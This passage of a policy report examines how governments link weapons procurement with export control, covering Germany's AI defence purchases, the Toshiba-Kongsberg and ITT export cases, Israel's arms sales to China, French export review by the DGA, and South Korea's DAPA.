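Nelson's description of Germany as reluctant to spend on defence was out of date within two years. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government set up a €100 billion special fund for the Bundeswehr, and large purchases are now routine. On one day in November 2026, parliament's budget committee released just over €2.5 billion for five projects, according to hartpunkt's *Haushaltsausschuss billigt fünf Rüstungsvorhaben im Wert von 2,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026).

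The Bundeswehr's procurement office, BAAINBw, has also become a significant customer for AI. In August 2023 it hired a consortium that included Helsing, a Munich company founded two years earlier, to build the AI development platform for the joint European fighter (Helsing, 2023). When the fighter project failed, Germany went ahead with its own software for linking aircraft, drones and sensors. The Next Web's *Germany wants Helsing to build the brain of its next air war* (2026) reports that the defence ministry was preparing a €580 million contract with Helsing, which would also cover two experimental uncrewed combat aircraft.

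The planned contract differs from an off-the-shelf purchase in ways that affect control. The state would pay Helsing's costs up to a ceiling and would own the reference architecture, the blueprint that other suppliers' systems must fit. In November 2026 Helsing gave BAAINBw the source code of the project's central software, according to hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026). Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026) describes the software as state-owned.

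A government that owns software has more say over who else receives it than one that rents a commercial product, as Nelson's argument would suggest. But the state reportedly took ownership to let other suppliers build on the design and to avoid depending on one company. This may even weaken secrecy, since each new supplier needs some of the technical details. The ministry also invoked a national security exemption, but to avoid an open EU tender rather than to restrict exports.

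Other German purchases may look more like technology push. The Bundeswehr is evaluating 30 AI tools to speed up battlefield decisions. Its cyber commander hopes for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and expects full introduction in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026). hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026) reports that Helsing has presented Clarity, a product in which AI agents help to find targets and assign weapons to them.

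Across Europe, the main political concern is dependence on American suppliers. *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve et al., 2026) describes defence ministries looking for ways to rely less on Palantir, an American company whose software combines and analyses military data. In July 2026 President Macron and Chancellor Merz signed a declaration on a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence. The backbone would start from a French system called Arcadia, according to *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (Stanciuc, 2026). The search may take time. Some officials think Europe has nothing that matches Palantir's scale and operational experience, according to *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* (The Jerusalem Post).

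Buying from European companies affects who controls later exports. German officials decide whether to license Helsing's exports from Germany, while the US government decides on exports of Palantir's American technology. But European governments want this independence mainly so that nobody can cut their own forces off from the software. Keeping the software from third countries is a separate aim, and a European company with high development costs has a strong incentive to sell abroad.

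### European money for research with two uses

Governments can also influence technology through research grants, long before they buy anything. Until recently the EU kept civilian and military research money apart. Horizon Europe, its main research programme for 2021 to 2027, pays only for work on exclusively civil applications, while the European Defence Fund has supported military projects since 2017. Most German universities went further and adopted "civil clauses", which commit them to research for peaceful purposes.

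SIPRI's 2026 analysis describes how this division is weakening. European governments increasingly fund research that is "dual-use by design", in which researchers consider and enable both civilian and military applications from the start. An EU regulation of December 2025 allowed the EIC Accelerator, which funds start-ups close to the market, to support dual-use and military companies. The regulation also made dual-use work an objective of the Digital Europe Programme, which covers subjects including AI and supercomputing. The European Commission has also proposed opening the next Horizon programme, for 2028 to 2034, to dual-use projects.

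German politicians have also put pressure on the civil clauses. In March 2026 a court ruled that Bavaria could not force universities to work with the military but could forbid them to adopt civil clauses.

SIPRI worries mainly that more organisations will hold knowledge of military value, giving foreign governments and armed groups more places to look for it. *The Militarization of Technology* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) similarly argues that the approach widens the range of companies and institutes involved in producing military equipment. SIPRI also points to misuse, such as the use of facial recognition by security forces that violate human rights.

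Export controls may not catch this dual-use research. A grant does not by itself bring the results under control, because licensing depends on control lists and on who will use an item and for what. Officials also use a nine-step scale of technical maturity to judge whether work is still basic research, and they usually exempt the first two steps. That test works less well when a project has military uses in view from the start. The companies that researchers set up to sell their results can also be numerous and hard for licensing offices to find.

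The most relevant gap in coordination is between the agencies that fund research and the offices that license exports. SIPRI finds that funding agencies are learning about research security in general but know less about export controls, and that their application forms can lack guidance on the subject. It suggests that agencies ask applicants about exports, or fund only those with a compliance programme. Either step would make export controls part of the funding decision, before there is anything to export.

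These warnings concern a policy that is still being developed, and SIPRI does not count cases in which such research has leaked. The change could even help with the problem Nelson saw in German institutes. Researchers who believe their work is purely civilian may never think to ask for a licence, but those who accept dual-use funding have at least been told that their work has military uses. Whether they act on this will depend partly on what the funding agency asks them.

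### Whether the separation has narrowed

The gap Nelson described has narrowed somewhat since 2020, mainly among ministries and within EU-funded projects, but different offices still handle buying and licensing. BAAINBw, which handles buying, belongs to the defence ministry, while the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), which handles licensing, belongs to the economy ministry. According to its *Export Control* page, BAFA aims to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction and illegal arms trading, and to ensure that German exports do not worsen conflicts or repression.

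Germany's defence ministry had a say over some exports well before the recent changes. *A restrictive, responsible policy on the export of military equipment*, an older page from the economy ministry (BMWK), explains that the ministry decides on exports of "war weapons" in agreement with the foreign and defence ministries. BAFA licenses other military equipment. Disputed or especially important cases went to the Federal Security Council, a cabinet committee that was already deciding on exports in 2002. Nelson's "little interaction" therefore understates the contact between ministries over war weapons. But the page describes no such requirement for dual-use goods, which come under an EU regulation.

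In August 2025 a new National Security Council took over this work. Under the German Federal Government's *Terms of Reference of the National Security Council* (2026), a permanent committee on arms exports includes the defence and economy ministries and makes preliminary decisions where it can. Ministers must also keep the council informed of plans that are especially significant for security, which could include a large AI purchase.

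The council's power over dual-use technology is weaker. It "may also discuss" important strategic questions about such exports, but it is not required to. The ministry for digital affairs sits on the council but not on the arms export committee, although that committee could face decisions about military software.

A more direct link dates from February 2026. Luther's *News on export control* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a new general licence for military software and technology in projects under the European Defence Fund. Participants no longer need a separate licence for each transfer if they declare the end use or sign a grant agreement with a lasting reservation on re-export. This counts as coordination because the rules tie the licensing procedure to EU funding. The licence is meant to speed up joint projects, much as the Pentagon moved its licence reviewers to support arms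 sales.

Urgency has had the same effect on exports outside the EU. In March 2026 the economy ministry issued a six-month authorisation that let companies send certain air and maritime defence goods to several Gulf states and Ukraine without first applying to BAFA, according to MIA's *Berlin eases some defence export rules for Gulf states, Ukraine* (2026). Within weeks the ministry replaced it with a version that made exports to the Gulf easier to track. Table.Media's *Arms exports to the Gulf* (2026) reports that the ministry denied tightening the rules, while critics saw the change as a response to lax practice.

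Germany approved a record €13.11 billion of arms exports in 2025 on preliminary figures, up from €12.83 billion in 2024, with Ukraine the largest recipient, according to osna.fm's *Germany's 2025 Arms Export Record Tops €13 Billion*. General licences leave BAFA's staff more time for difficult cases, but neither these licences nor the new council's terms of reference require BAAINBw to consult BAFA before choosing a product. If the Bundeswehr bought Clarity, BAFA would normally be involved only when Helsing wanted to export it.

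## Toshiba in 1987 and ITT in 2007: punishing suppliers the armed forces needed

The US government used its power as a buyer in response to two well-documented export violations, which help to test Nelson's claim that procurement and non-proliferation offices connect only after a crisis. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for cutting submarine propellers. In 2007 ITT, the leading maker of night-vision equipment for the American armed forces, pleaded guilty to sending restricted technical data abroad without a licence.

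### Machines for quieter submarines

A smoother propeller makes a submarine quieter and harder to track. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) traces an order for propeller-milling machines from Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with KGB connections, through Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company, to Toshiba Machine. Toshiba Corporation owned 50.8 per cent of Toshiba Machine. Under a $17.4 million deal in April 1981, Toshiba Machine supplied four computer-controlled milling machines, each two storeys high, that could move along nine axes at once and cut propellers 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, provided the controllers and software. Four five-axis machines followed under a $10.7 million deal in April 1983.

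CoCom, the West's Cold War embargo committee, banned sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model to a civilian site in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norway's trade ministry that its controllers were for the simpler machines, and both ministries approved the exports. Toshiba later hired an American law firm to investigate. The lawyer who led the investigation told the Christian Science Monitor that the highest level of Toshiba Machine had authorised the sales. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reported that the law firm found, among other things, that records had been burned and whistle-blowers stifled.

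Accounts of the discovery differ. In one, a Wako Koeki employee tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, then reported the sale to CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other evidence. The affair became public in 1987, more than two years after the last machines had started operating. Officials who bought equipment for the American forces play no part in either account.

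Japan and Norway issued the permits for the sale, so closer contact between American buyers and American licensing officers could not have stopped it. Trade ministries in Tokyo and Oslo accepted the companies' descriptions of their own products without checking them. Norway's government also owned Kongsberg, one of the companies whose exports it was licensing. King's College London notes that Kongsberg's links to the state made investigators reluctant to look further.

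### The disputed damage

King's College London reports estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion in 1980s prices, but names no study behind either figure. That range is too wide to be much help in setting a penalty. *Is Tokyo Fulfilling Lenin's Prediction?* (Conboy, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, put the cost to American defences at several billion dollars. Critics also alleged that the machines had made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter.

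There are reasons to doubt that eight machines did so much. Only two of the nine-axis machines were in place by December 1983, and the five-axis ones were working by late 1984, so none of them can explain why a submarine was already quiet before then. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that Norwegian police found French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported the company's claim that the Soviet Union already had the technology, though Toshiba had an obvious interest in saying so. If the police were right, Toshiba's sales may have done less harm than people thought, even if Western sales as a whole may have done more.

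### The 1988 ban on buying from Toshiba and Kongsberg

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million. A Tokyo court convicted the company and two executives in March 1988, but only for supplying parts and software after the original sale of the machines. The three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale itself had expired (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*). Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

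Many in Congress wanted harsher penalties. One member publicly smashed a Toshiba radio, and in July 1987 Japan's trade minister made an emergency visit to Washington while lawmakers considered banning Toshiba's televisions, computers and other electronics for two to five years, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The Reagan administration was less keen on mandatory penalties. In a September statement kept by the Reagan Library (1987), it argued that technology diversion was a broader problem than these companies' violations. An administration paper held by the CIA (1987) credited Japan and Norway with strengthening their laws.

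Congress imposed penalties anyway, in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of August 1988. *Executive Order 12661* (1988), which President Reagan issued to carry out the law, barred every federal agency from buying from Toshiba Machine, Toshiba Corporation, Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk or Kongsberg Trading Company for three years from 28 December. A separate import ban covered only Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading, so Toshiba Corporation lost federal contracts but could still sell televisions to American households.

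The order let the Defense Secretary decide on exceptions for defence goods and services. Congress also passed a permanent version of the ban for future violators, now in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, which spells out what such exceptions cover. The President may not apply the ban to defence purchases:

- under existing contracts, including options to order more for operational needs
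- from a company that is the only source of an essential item, if the President finds that no alternative supplier can be identified
- that are essential to national security under an agreement to produce weapons jointly with another country

Spare parts, routine servicing and components essential to American products were also exempt. Congress restricted the resale of the companies' products in shops on military bases, but exempted microwave ovens made or assembled in the United States, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

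The ban coordinated export control with procurement, because it legally restricted what government offices could buy after an export violation. It also followed a crisis, as Nelson's claim would predict. But its exceptions were widest for the suppliers the armed forces most needed, so it had the least effect on those companies.

The law also required the Defense Secretary to report each year, after consulting State and Commerce, on how much illegal transfers had added to defence spending. For future violations serious enough to trigger the mandatory ban, the Secretary must also determine the cost of restoring American military readiness, and the Attorney General may sue the violator for that amount. Given the dispute over Toshiba, a court would have had trouble deciding the amount.

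### What the Army knew about ITT

American military buyers had much closer ties to ITT than to Toshiba. ITT's night-vision division in Roanoke, Virginia, had supplied the US military for more than thirty years, and its engineers developed new equipment with government scientists. The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which ITT accepted as part of its settlement, describes export violations from the 1980s to 2006. In 1998 a manager ordered an illegal shipment over an employee's written objection. ITT's defence management later put that manager in charge of export compliance.

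ITT's guilty plea on illegal exports concerned the light interference filter, a coated lens that protects night-vision equipment from laser weapons. The government had classified part of the filter's specification as secret and forbidden its release to any foreigner, including allies. When ITT pressed its Californian supplier to cut the price, the supplier asked the State Department for permission to have the uncoated lens made in Shanghai. The department refused in August 1999.

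That supplier later gave up the work. In April 2001 an ITT manager sent drawings of the filter to a company in Singapore, which sent a version to a factory in China. The factory made thousands of the lenses. Another manager posted the secret specification to a British company that had no clearance to receive it.

Army staff came close to discovering ITT's plan several times that spring. An ITT manager asked an employee of the Army's night-vision laboratory whether a foreign company could coat the lenses, and the employee said it would be very hard to arrange. On 5 April the Army sent ITT a new copy of the secret specification, unaware that ITT meant to export it. By the end of May ITT was so short of filters that it asked the Army to let it store equipment in a warehouse until they arrived.

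On 13 June an ITT employee mentioned to a laboratory employee that the filters were coming from abroad. The laboratory employee asked how that was possible when no foreigner was allowed to see the specification, and the ITT employee had no answer. The Pentagon's security service soon told ITT to get the specification back, and Pentagon criminal investigators opened a case on 1 August. The Army's own technical staff appear to have exposed the leak through this chance conversation.

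Rules linking buyers and controllers did exist. To export a classified document, a company needed the agreement of the government contracting office as well as a State Department licence. On 7 August 2001, State rejected ITT's application to send a filter drawing to Britain and told the company to get the Army's agreement, especially the laboratory's, before applying again. The rule let the buying side change an export decision years before the guilty plea, but ITT could avoid it by not asking for permission.

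Information seems to have travelled less well from licensing officials to the Army. The Justice Department's account does not mention anyone telling the Army about the State Department's 1999 refusal. If the Army's programme staff had been told, they would have known almost two years before the leak that a supplier was looking to China for part of a secret device.

There was a larger gap in the oversight of the goggles themselves. ITT had bought almost all its military night-vision optics from the Singapore company since the 1980s. In September 2000 State let ITT share certain documents with that company but forbade production without a further agreement, partly because Singapore was a known route for military technology to reach China. Production continued anyway, and ITT kept supplying the military. ITT's application had identified the government contract for the goggles, so State could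 have asked the buying office where the lenses came from.

In December 2003 ITT admitted that production had continued for years and said it could not supply goggles to the military unless State lifted the prohibition. Because the country was at war and the military needed the goggles, State changed its licensing decision in favour of a company that had broken the rules. It lifted the prohibition but kept its other conditions.

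### The $100 million penalty

State's first settlement with ITT was mild. In October 2004 the company paid $8 million for several sets of violations, including its failure to recover night-vision equipment lent to foreign customers, but it admitted no wrongdoing and avoided the main effects of an export ban. State had relied partly on ITT's assurance in 2000 that it had "recently discovered" the problem, although at least 27 employees and managers had received a list of overdue equipment two years earlier. ITT also reported one set of goggles as unrecoverable without explaining that a foreign defence minister had kept it as a gift.

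In the more serious criminal case, ITT agreed in March 2007 to plead guilty to exporting the filter data without a licence and to leaving important facts out of its reports to the State Department. Prosecutors deferred a further charge over the Enhanced Night Vision Goggle. The Army had paid ITT $7.2 million to develop the goggle, which combines night vision with thermal imaging. ITT had shared the designs with engineers in Singapore, two of them Chinese citizens, and later used a company near Rochester, New York, as a front for the exports.

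The Justice Department's *ITT Corporation to Pay $100 Million Penalty and Plead Guilty* (2007) called ITT the first major defence contractor convicted of a crime under the Arms Export Control Act. The $100 million penalty had four parts.

| Part | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $2 million | The legal maximum for the guilty pleas |
| Forfeiture | $28 million | Proceeds of the illegal exports |
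| Civil penalty | $20 million | Payable to the State Department |
| Deferred penalty | $50 million | Suspended for five years while ITT spent money on approved night-vision work |

Each dollar ITT spent developing and fielding advanced night vision reduced its $50 million deferred penalty by a dollar. *Statement of U.S. Attorney John Brownlee on the Guilty Plea of ITT* (2007) described the penalty as restitution to American soldiers, whom Brownlee considered the main victims. Westfair Online's *Justice Dept Serves Notice to Contractors* described it as an agreement to spend money on developing better night vision rather than a real payment.

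ITT would probably have done some of this research anyway, so the real cost depended on how much of the work was new. The U.S. Army's *Administrative Compliance Agreement* with ITT limited how lenient this arrangement could be. ITT had to propose projects each year to the Army's night-vision laboratory, which could reject any of them. It could not pass the costs on to the government, and it owed whatever remained unspent after five years. The government also gained the right to share the technology with ITT's competitors for future contracts, which could make the Army less dependent on ITT.

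### How ITT kept its defence contracts

A conviction under the Arms Export Control Act normally bars a company from receiving arms export licences. The State Department's *Statutory Debarment of ITT Corporation Pursuant to the Arms Export Control Act* (2007) applied the ban only to the Night Vision Division, for three years, and let it apply for reinstatement after one year. The division could still seek licences for exports that supported US government contracts or coalition partners, according to the department's notice to exporters, *ITT Night Vision Debarment*.

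In a separate decision in October 2007, the Army official responsible for suspending contractors chose, on behalf of the whole US government, not to ban ITT from government contracts. He judged that monitoring would protect the government well enough. ITT accepted an independent monitor for up to five years, with quarterly reports to the Army.

The Army kept buying from ITT, and in February 2008 Photonics Online (2008) reported a new order under a contract worth up to $1.39 billion to the company. The entire $100 million penalty was about 7 per cent of that contract's potential value, although the contract figure is revenue and not profit. The Army had few alternatives for some products. ITT was one of two companies on the main goggle contract of 2005, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *ITT Awarded 100 Percent of U.S. Army's Order*, but Defense Daily's *ITT Remains Sole Supplier of Aviation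 Goggles And Tubes For U.S. Army* reports that pilots depended on ITT alone. Roosevelt, a Defense Daily reporter, described ITT as the only provider of the Enhanced Night Vision Goggle too, and reported a further $24.4 million order for the device whose designs ITT had sent abroad.

### The difficulty of punishing a supplier the buyer needs

Barring a supplier from contracts can hurt the buyer as much as the company. If the Army had stopped buying from ITT in 2007, pilots would have gone without new goggles until another company could make them. A supplier that knows this can expect exceptions, which weakens the threat of a ban. The same problem arose outside export control when the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026.

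The military's dependence on ITT clearly softened the company's treatment in 2003, when State lifted its production ban because the military needed the equipment. It also explains why the export ban spared US government contracts. The evidence that it saved ITT from a contracting ban is weaker. In its agreement, the Army cited ITT's promised reforms, not a shortage of suppliers, as the reason for not imposing one. Brownlee gave other reasons for the terms of the criminal settlement. ITT's lawyers had resisted the investigation for about three years while the time limit for charges ran down, which left prosecutors with what he called "a limited criminal case". A new chief executive then ordered full cooperation.

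In the Toshiba case, Congress instead wrote the exceptions into law, where companies and allies could read them, and made the rest of the ban mandatory. With ITT, officials negotiated the terms one at a time with a company they already depended on. This let them fit the penalty to the Army's needs, and they used part of it to pay for better equipment. But other contractors could not tell from the outcome what penalty a similar offence would bring.

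### What remained after the penalties

The purchasing ban on Toshiba and Kongsberg ended after three years. The permanent version, which still links purchasing to export enforcement, remains in the US Code, but it applies only to violations of controls agreed in CoCom, and its mandatory penalties also require a gain in Soviet bloc capabilities. Neither CoCom nor the Soviet bloc exists any more. In 2018 Congress repealed the section requiring the annual report in which the President was to list any such sanctions.

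The ITT case left a link between enforcement agencies, but the link was not new. Pentagon criminal investigators had worked on the case with customs agents since the early 2000s, and a Justice Department list of prosecutions from October 2007 includes an Iran case that they investigated with BIS, customs agents and the FBI. The Pentagon investigators enforce the law after a suspected violation and do not choose suppliers or write contracts.

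The Army's agreement with ITT came closer to regular coordination between procurement and export-control offices. For up to five years, an Army legal office received regular reports on ITT's compliance with export law, and it could reconsider banning the company from contracts if ITT broke the terms. The agreement allowed the Army to share what it learned with other departments but did not require it to. It covered only ITT and expired no later than October 2012.

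## Israel, France and South Korea: defence ministries that both buy and control

Some governments give one defence ministry, or even one agency, a role in both buying weapons and deciding who else may have them. If separate offices are the main reason controls come late, these governments should impose them earlier than the United States or Germany. Israel, France and South Korea are good test cases because all three export arms on a large scale and involve their buying organisations in export licensing.

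### Israel's arms trade with China

Until 2006, SIBAT, a unit of Israel's defence ministry, both promoted and licensed arms exports. *Between Beijing and Washington* (Evron, 2013) describes a system in which a few officials, mainly from the defence establishment, probably decided case by case. They refused exports mainly because sensitive technology might leak to hostile states or groups. They largely left out the foreign ministry, which might have warned them of diplomatic trouble.

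As a buyer, the defence ministry also had a reason to favour exports. Under aid agreements with the United States, Israel spends much of its weapons budget with American suppliers, so its own manufacturers have to sell abroad. Eilam (2007), in *Defense Export Control in 2007*, estimated that 80 per cent of their development and production was intended for export and 20 per cent for the Israeli forces. Foreign customers were therefore paying for most of an industry that Israel had built to reduce its dependence on other countries.

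China became one of those customers in the late 1970s. Prime Minister Menachem Begin and two of his ministers took it off the list of banned destinations, partly because the fall of the Shah threatened the industry's sales to Iran. Evron estimates that by 2000 the two countries had made more than sixty defence deals worth $1 billion to $2 billion.

### The Phalcon radar aircraft

In 1996 Israel agreed to supply China with the Phalcon, an airborne radar system that can track many targets in the air and on the surface at long range. Israeli engineers were to fit it to Russian-built aircraft. Boese's *Israel Halts Chinese Phalcon Deal* gives an estimated price of $1 billion for four systems. American officials feared that the aircraft would tip the military balance in the Taiwan Strait towards China.

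American export law gave Washington little power over the sale, because Israel said that the Phalcon contained no protected American technology and Washington never disputed this. According to the Middle East Institute, New Delhi, Israel kept the United States informed from the start of talks in 1994–95, and the Clinton administration neither fully approved nor objected. Boese says that the United States had long opposed the sale but did so publicly only in autumn 1999, when the first aircraft arrived in Israel to be fitted with the system. In both accounts, years of exchanging information did not change the decision to sell.

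Threats to American aid led Israel to cancel the Phalcon sale to China. Defense Secretary William Cohen objected forcefully on a visit in April 2000, and five senators hinted that the sale could cost Israel a multibillion-dollar aid package then under discussion. Representative Sonny Callahan proposed withholding $250 million, the price of one Phalcon, unless the Pentagon certified that the deal did not threaten US security. Prime Minister Ehud Barak, who had let China's president believe that Israel would deliver, told President Clinton on 11 July 2000 that it would not. Israel eventually agreed to pay China $350 million in compensation, according to The Forward's *U.S. Suspends Cooperation With Israel on Fighter Jet*.

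The dispute ended one sale but left the licensing system largely unchanged. The two governments set up consultations on defence exports to China, including a joint monitoring arrangement in 2003, while SIBAT continued to both promote and license exports.

### The Harpy drones and the F-35

The next dispute concerned the Harpy, an Israeli drone that homes in on radar transmitters and destroys them. Israel had sold Harpies to China in the 1990s, and China later sent some back for what Israel described as maintenance under the original contract. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales* reported that American officials suspected an upgrade, possibly with sensors that could find radar sites even when they were switched off. The officials also said that Israel had broken the 2003 monitoring arrangement. In December 2004 Israeli television reported that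 a senior Pentagon official, Douglas Feith, had demanded the resignation of the Israeli defence ministry's director general for concealing what the deal involved.

This time the Pentagon used joint weapons programmes as leverage. In 2005 it stopped sharing F-35 information with Israel, a "security cooperation" partner in the programme, though it still planned to sell Israel the finished aircraft. The Washington Times (2005) reported that the Pentagon had also limited Israel's part in a range of other defence programmes. A spokesman told The Forward that the Pentagon was not comfortable sharing some technology until the two sides had settled the matter. The suspension therefore put pressure on Israel and kept American designs away from a partner that might pass them on.

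The Pentagon was in a much stronger position than the Army had been with ITT. It could develop the F-35 without Israel, but Israel wanted about 100 of the aircraft, used American technology in many of its own weapons and received billions of dollars in aid each year. In May 2005 the House of Representatives added to the pressure by passing a bill to bar the Pentagon for five years from buying from any company that transferred arms to China. The bill resembled the earlier ban on Toshiba and could have hurt Israeli manufacturers badly.

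On 16 August 2005 the Israeli and US defence ministries announced a classified understanding. Israel agreed to adopt export controls from the Wassenaar Arrangement without becoming a member, reorganise its own export controls, and consult the United States about arms sales to China.

Accounts differ on how much control Washington gained. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal* reported that a Pentagon spokesman denied the understanding created a veto. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel, US sign agreement ending tension over drones to China* reported a belief that it effectively did. Evron, relying on Israeli press reports, writes that defence and dual-use exports to China now needed American approval, and that some deals fell through because approval took too long.

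The United States gave up some of its leverage early. Flight International had reported that Israel would stay out of the F-35 programme until its parliament passed a law restricting arms exports. But Globes' *Israel back in F-35 fighter project* (2005) reports that in November 2005 the two countries' defence ministers agreed to let Israel return without waiting for the law. Israel passed the law two years later. The United States probably still had some leverage then, because Israel had not yet received any of the aircraft and still depended on American aid and technology.

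The United States linked procurement to export control only while the dispute lasted. Senior American officials made Israel's access to F-35 information conditional on its exports and dropped the condition within months, while Israel made permanent changes to its institutions.

### Israel's export control agency and the 2007 law

Eilam reports that American officials traced the problem to Israel's practice of keeping the promoters and controllers of exports "under one umbrella" at the defence ministry. They wanted a system like the American one, with the foreign ministry in the lead. Israel took licensing away from SIBAT but gave it to a new division of the same ministry. That division, now called the Defense Export Control Agency (DECA), began work in July 2006. According to Defense News, the new agency and the law that followed were intended largely to calm American concerns.

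Under the Israeli Ministry of Defense's *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* (2007), a company needs a marketing licence before it promotes a defence product abroad or negotiates a sale, and then an export licence before it delivers. The ministry's director general is the licensing authority and can delegate the job to the head of the export control division.

Advisory committees make recommendations on marketing licences. Their members include defence ministry staff, two foreign ministry officials and people from the armed forces and intelligence services. A trade ministry official joins them for dual-use equipment. If a committee overrides the foreign ministry's objection, the dispute goes to senior officials of the defence and foreign ministries and, if they cannot agree, to a committee of ministers.

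Because of the marketing licence, someone from the armed forces who knows how Israeli troops use a product can object before the company approaches a foreign customer. In the American procedure for dual-use goods, reviewers usually see a sale only once the company has a customer. The Israeli rules let military users influence exports, but they do not require the ministry's buyers to consider exports when they choose what to buy.

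It is less certain that the old combined office caused the disputes. Eilam thinks the two governments mainly disagreed about how dangerous China was, and he suspects that American manufacturers also wanted to keep a competitor out. Begin had approved the trade with China, and Barak defended the Phalcon sale in person. An independent licensing office could hardly have overruled them, though it could have warned them.

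The ministry later took a harder line on China than Washington did, according to critics whom Evron cites. For example, it banned exports of homeland security equipment to China, which kept Israeli companies out of the security work for the 2008 Beijing Olympics while Western companies took part. The ministry still had an industry to support, but it had now lost access to weapons programmes because of proliferation, and its director general had come under American pressure to leave. The change fits the explanation that buyers ignore proliferation as long as others suffer the consequences. However, the evidence comes mostly from press criticism and concerns only China.

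Israel's most recent changes favour exporters. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee approved the first stage of a reform to process marketing licences and exporter registrations faster and to prepare for wider exemptions. The defence ministry said the reform would increase exports and strengthen the industry, according to *Israel Streamlines Defence Export Licensing Reform* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Israel targets $20 billion in defense exports by next year* reports that about 200 new defence exporters registered in 2026 and that the country hopes to reach $20 billion in annual defence exports by 2027.

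American leverage over Israel may also change. The Israeli defence ministry's director general, Amir Baram, is negotiating a defence agreement with the United States to replace decades of military aid, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Inside Amir Baram's mission to secure Israel's military future, defense ties*. Without that aid, Congress could not threaten to cut it, as it did over the Phalcon. Joint programmes under a new partnership could still give the Pentagon leverage, as the F-35 did.

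### France's procurement agency and the export committee

France has involved several ministries in arms export decisions since 1955, when a decree created an interministerial committee, the CIEEMG. The defence, foreign and economy ministries vote on it, and an office under the prime minister chairs it and usually signs the licences. The procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), buys weapons for the French forces. It also checks whether export applications are complete, gives technical advice and enters the defence ministry's opinion in the licensing system. The DGA cannot decide that opinion alone, because the military staff and the ministry's strategy directorate also contribute, and the minister's office settles disagreements.

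The French Ministry of Defence's *Directive n° 8049/DEF/CAB relative à la contribution du ministère de la défense* (2015) connects buying and control more closely than anything in the American procedures. When a company applies to export equipment that France is buying for its own forces under a major weapons programme, officials generally treat the equipment as "particularly sensitive". About 80 programmes fell into this group in 2015. Reviewers also consider the danger to French troops if an enemy obtains the equipment, and whether selling it too soon would harm a version still in development for French forces.

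Some of the work starts before any application. The military staff leads groups, which include DGA experts, that decide as early as possible which versions of a sensitive weapon France could safely export. French rules make the purchase of a weapon affect how officials treat later exports, whereas the Army's purchase in the American example of the photograph software has no such effect.

These links also suggest that the two sides can connect without a crisis. The 2015 directive replaced one from 2008 and required staff to continue the groups' existing work. It gave a 2011 change in licensing law as the reason for the new text and mentioned no breach or scandal, although an earlier one could have prompted the practice.

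The DGA's position also creates a conflict of interest. The directive lists one consideration in favour of a sensitive export: a manufacturer essential to French defence needs the sale to stay financially sound. The DGA leads the assessment of that need, including any effect on purchases for the French forces. Its international directorate also coordinates government support for arms exports while helping to write the rules that control them, according to the French Ministry of Defence.

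A 2020 report by the Assemblée nationale, the French lower house, found that refusals and applications withdrawn by companies together made up 2.5 per cent of all cases in 2019 and 20 per cent of the most sensitive ones. Claire Landais, who had run the office that chairs the committee, said the overall rate was low because companies do not apply for licences they expect the committee to refuse.

The system's design seemed robust to the members, but they could not observe the committee's deliberations, and officials would not show them any of the confidential guidelines on particular countries and weapons. They concluded that only the government could judge the quality of the reviews. Their figures also combine all exporters, so they cannot show whether the DGA is more lenient towards companies it buys from.

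Since 2014, French companies have applied for a single export licence while still looking for customers, and the French Ministry of Armed Forces' *Généralités sur le contrôle des exportations d'armement* (2026) confirms that they need one before they can sign a contract. Early review does not prevent every late reversal. After the conflict between Russia and Ukraine began in 2014, France decided not to deliver two amphibious warships that it had agreed to sell to Russia, at an estimated cost of €1 billion. Officials had changed their judgement of the customer; they already had technical knowledge of the ships because the French navy used the same class.

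Parliament has since gained a more regular role. A commission of members from both houses, set up to evaluate the government's arms export policy, first met in January 2025.

### South Korea's acquisition agency as a licensing office

South Korea's export controls began with a 1987 agreement with the United States. Lee (2013) explains in *South Korea's Export Control System* that South Korean companies had started to make goods restricted by the embargo committee CoCom, such as computers with 16-bit processors, and wanted to trade with communist countries. The United States offered South Korea easier access to American licences if it set up comprehensive controls.

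Lee attributes the agreement to these trends, not to a leak, so it is an example of governments acting on early signs. South Korea was slow to carry it out. It issued its first import and delivery certificates in 1990, and its legislature did not give the commerce minister power to require export permits until 1992. As with Israel, the pressure for controls came from the United States, which could offer or withhold access to its technology.

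South Korea joined buying and licensing later and for a different reason. It founded the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) in January 2006 as part of a general reform of weapons buying, according to Wikipedia's *Defense Acquisition Program Administration*. In the system Lee describes, DAPA also licenses exports of major weapons and of listed dual-use goods that the foreign customer wants for military purposes. The trade ministry licenses less important military equipment and other dual-use goods, and a separate commission licenses nuclear items.

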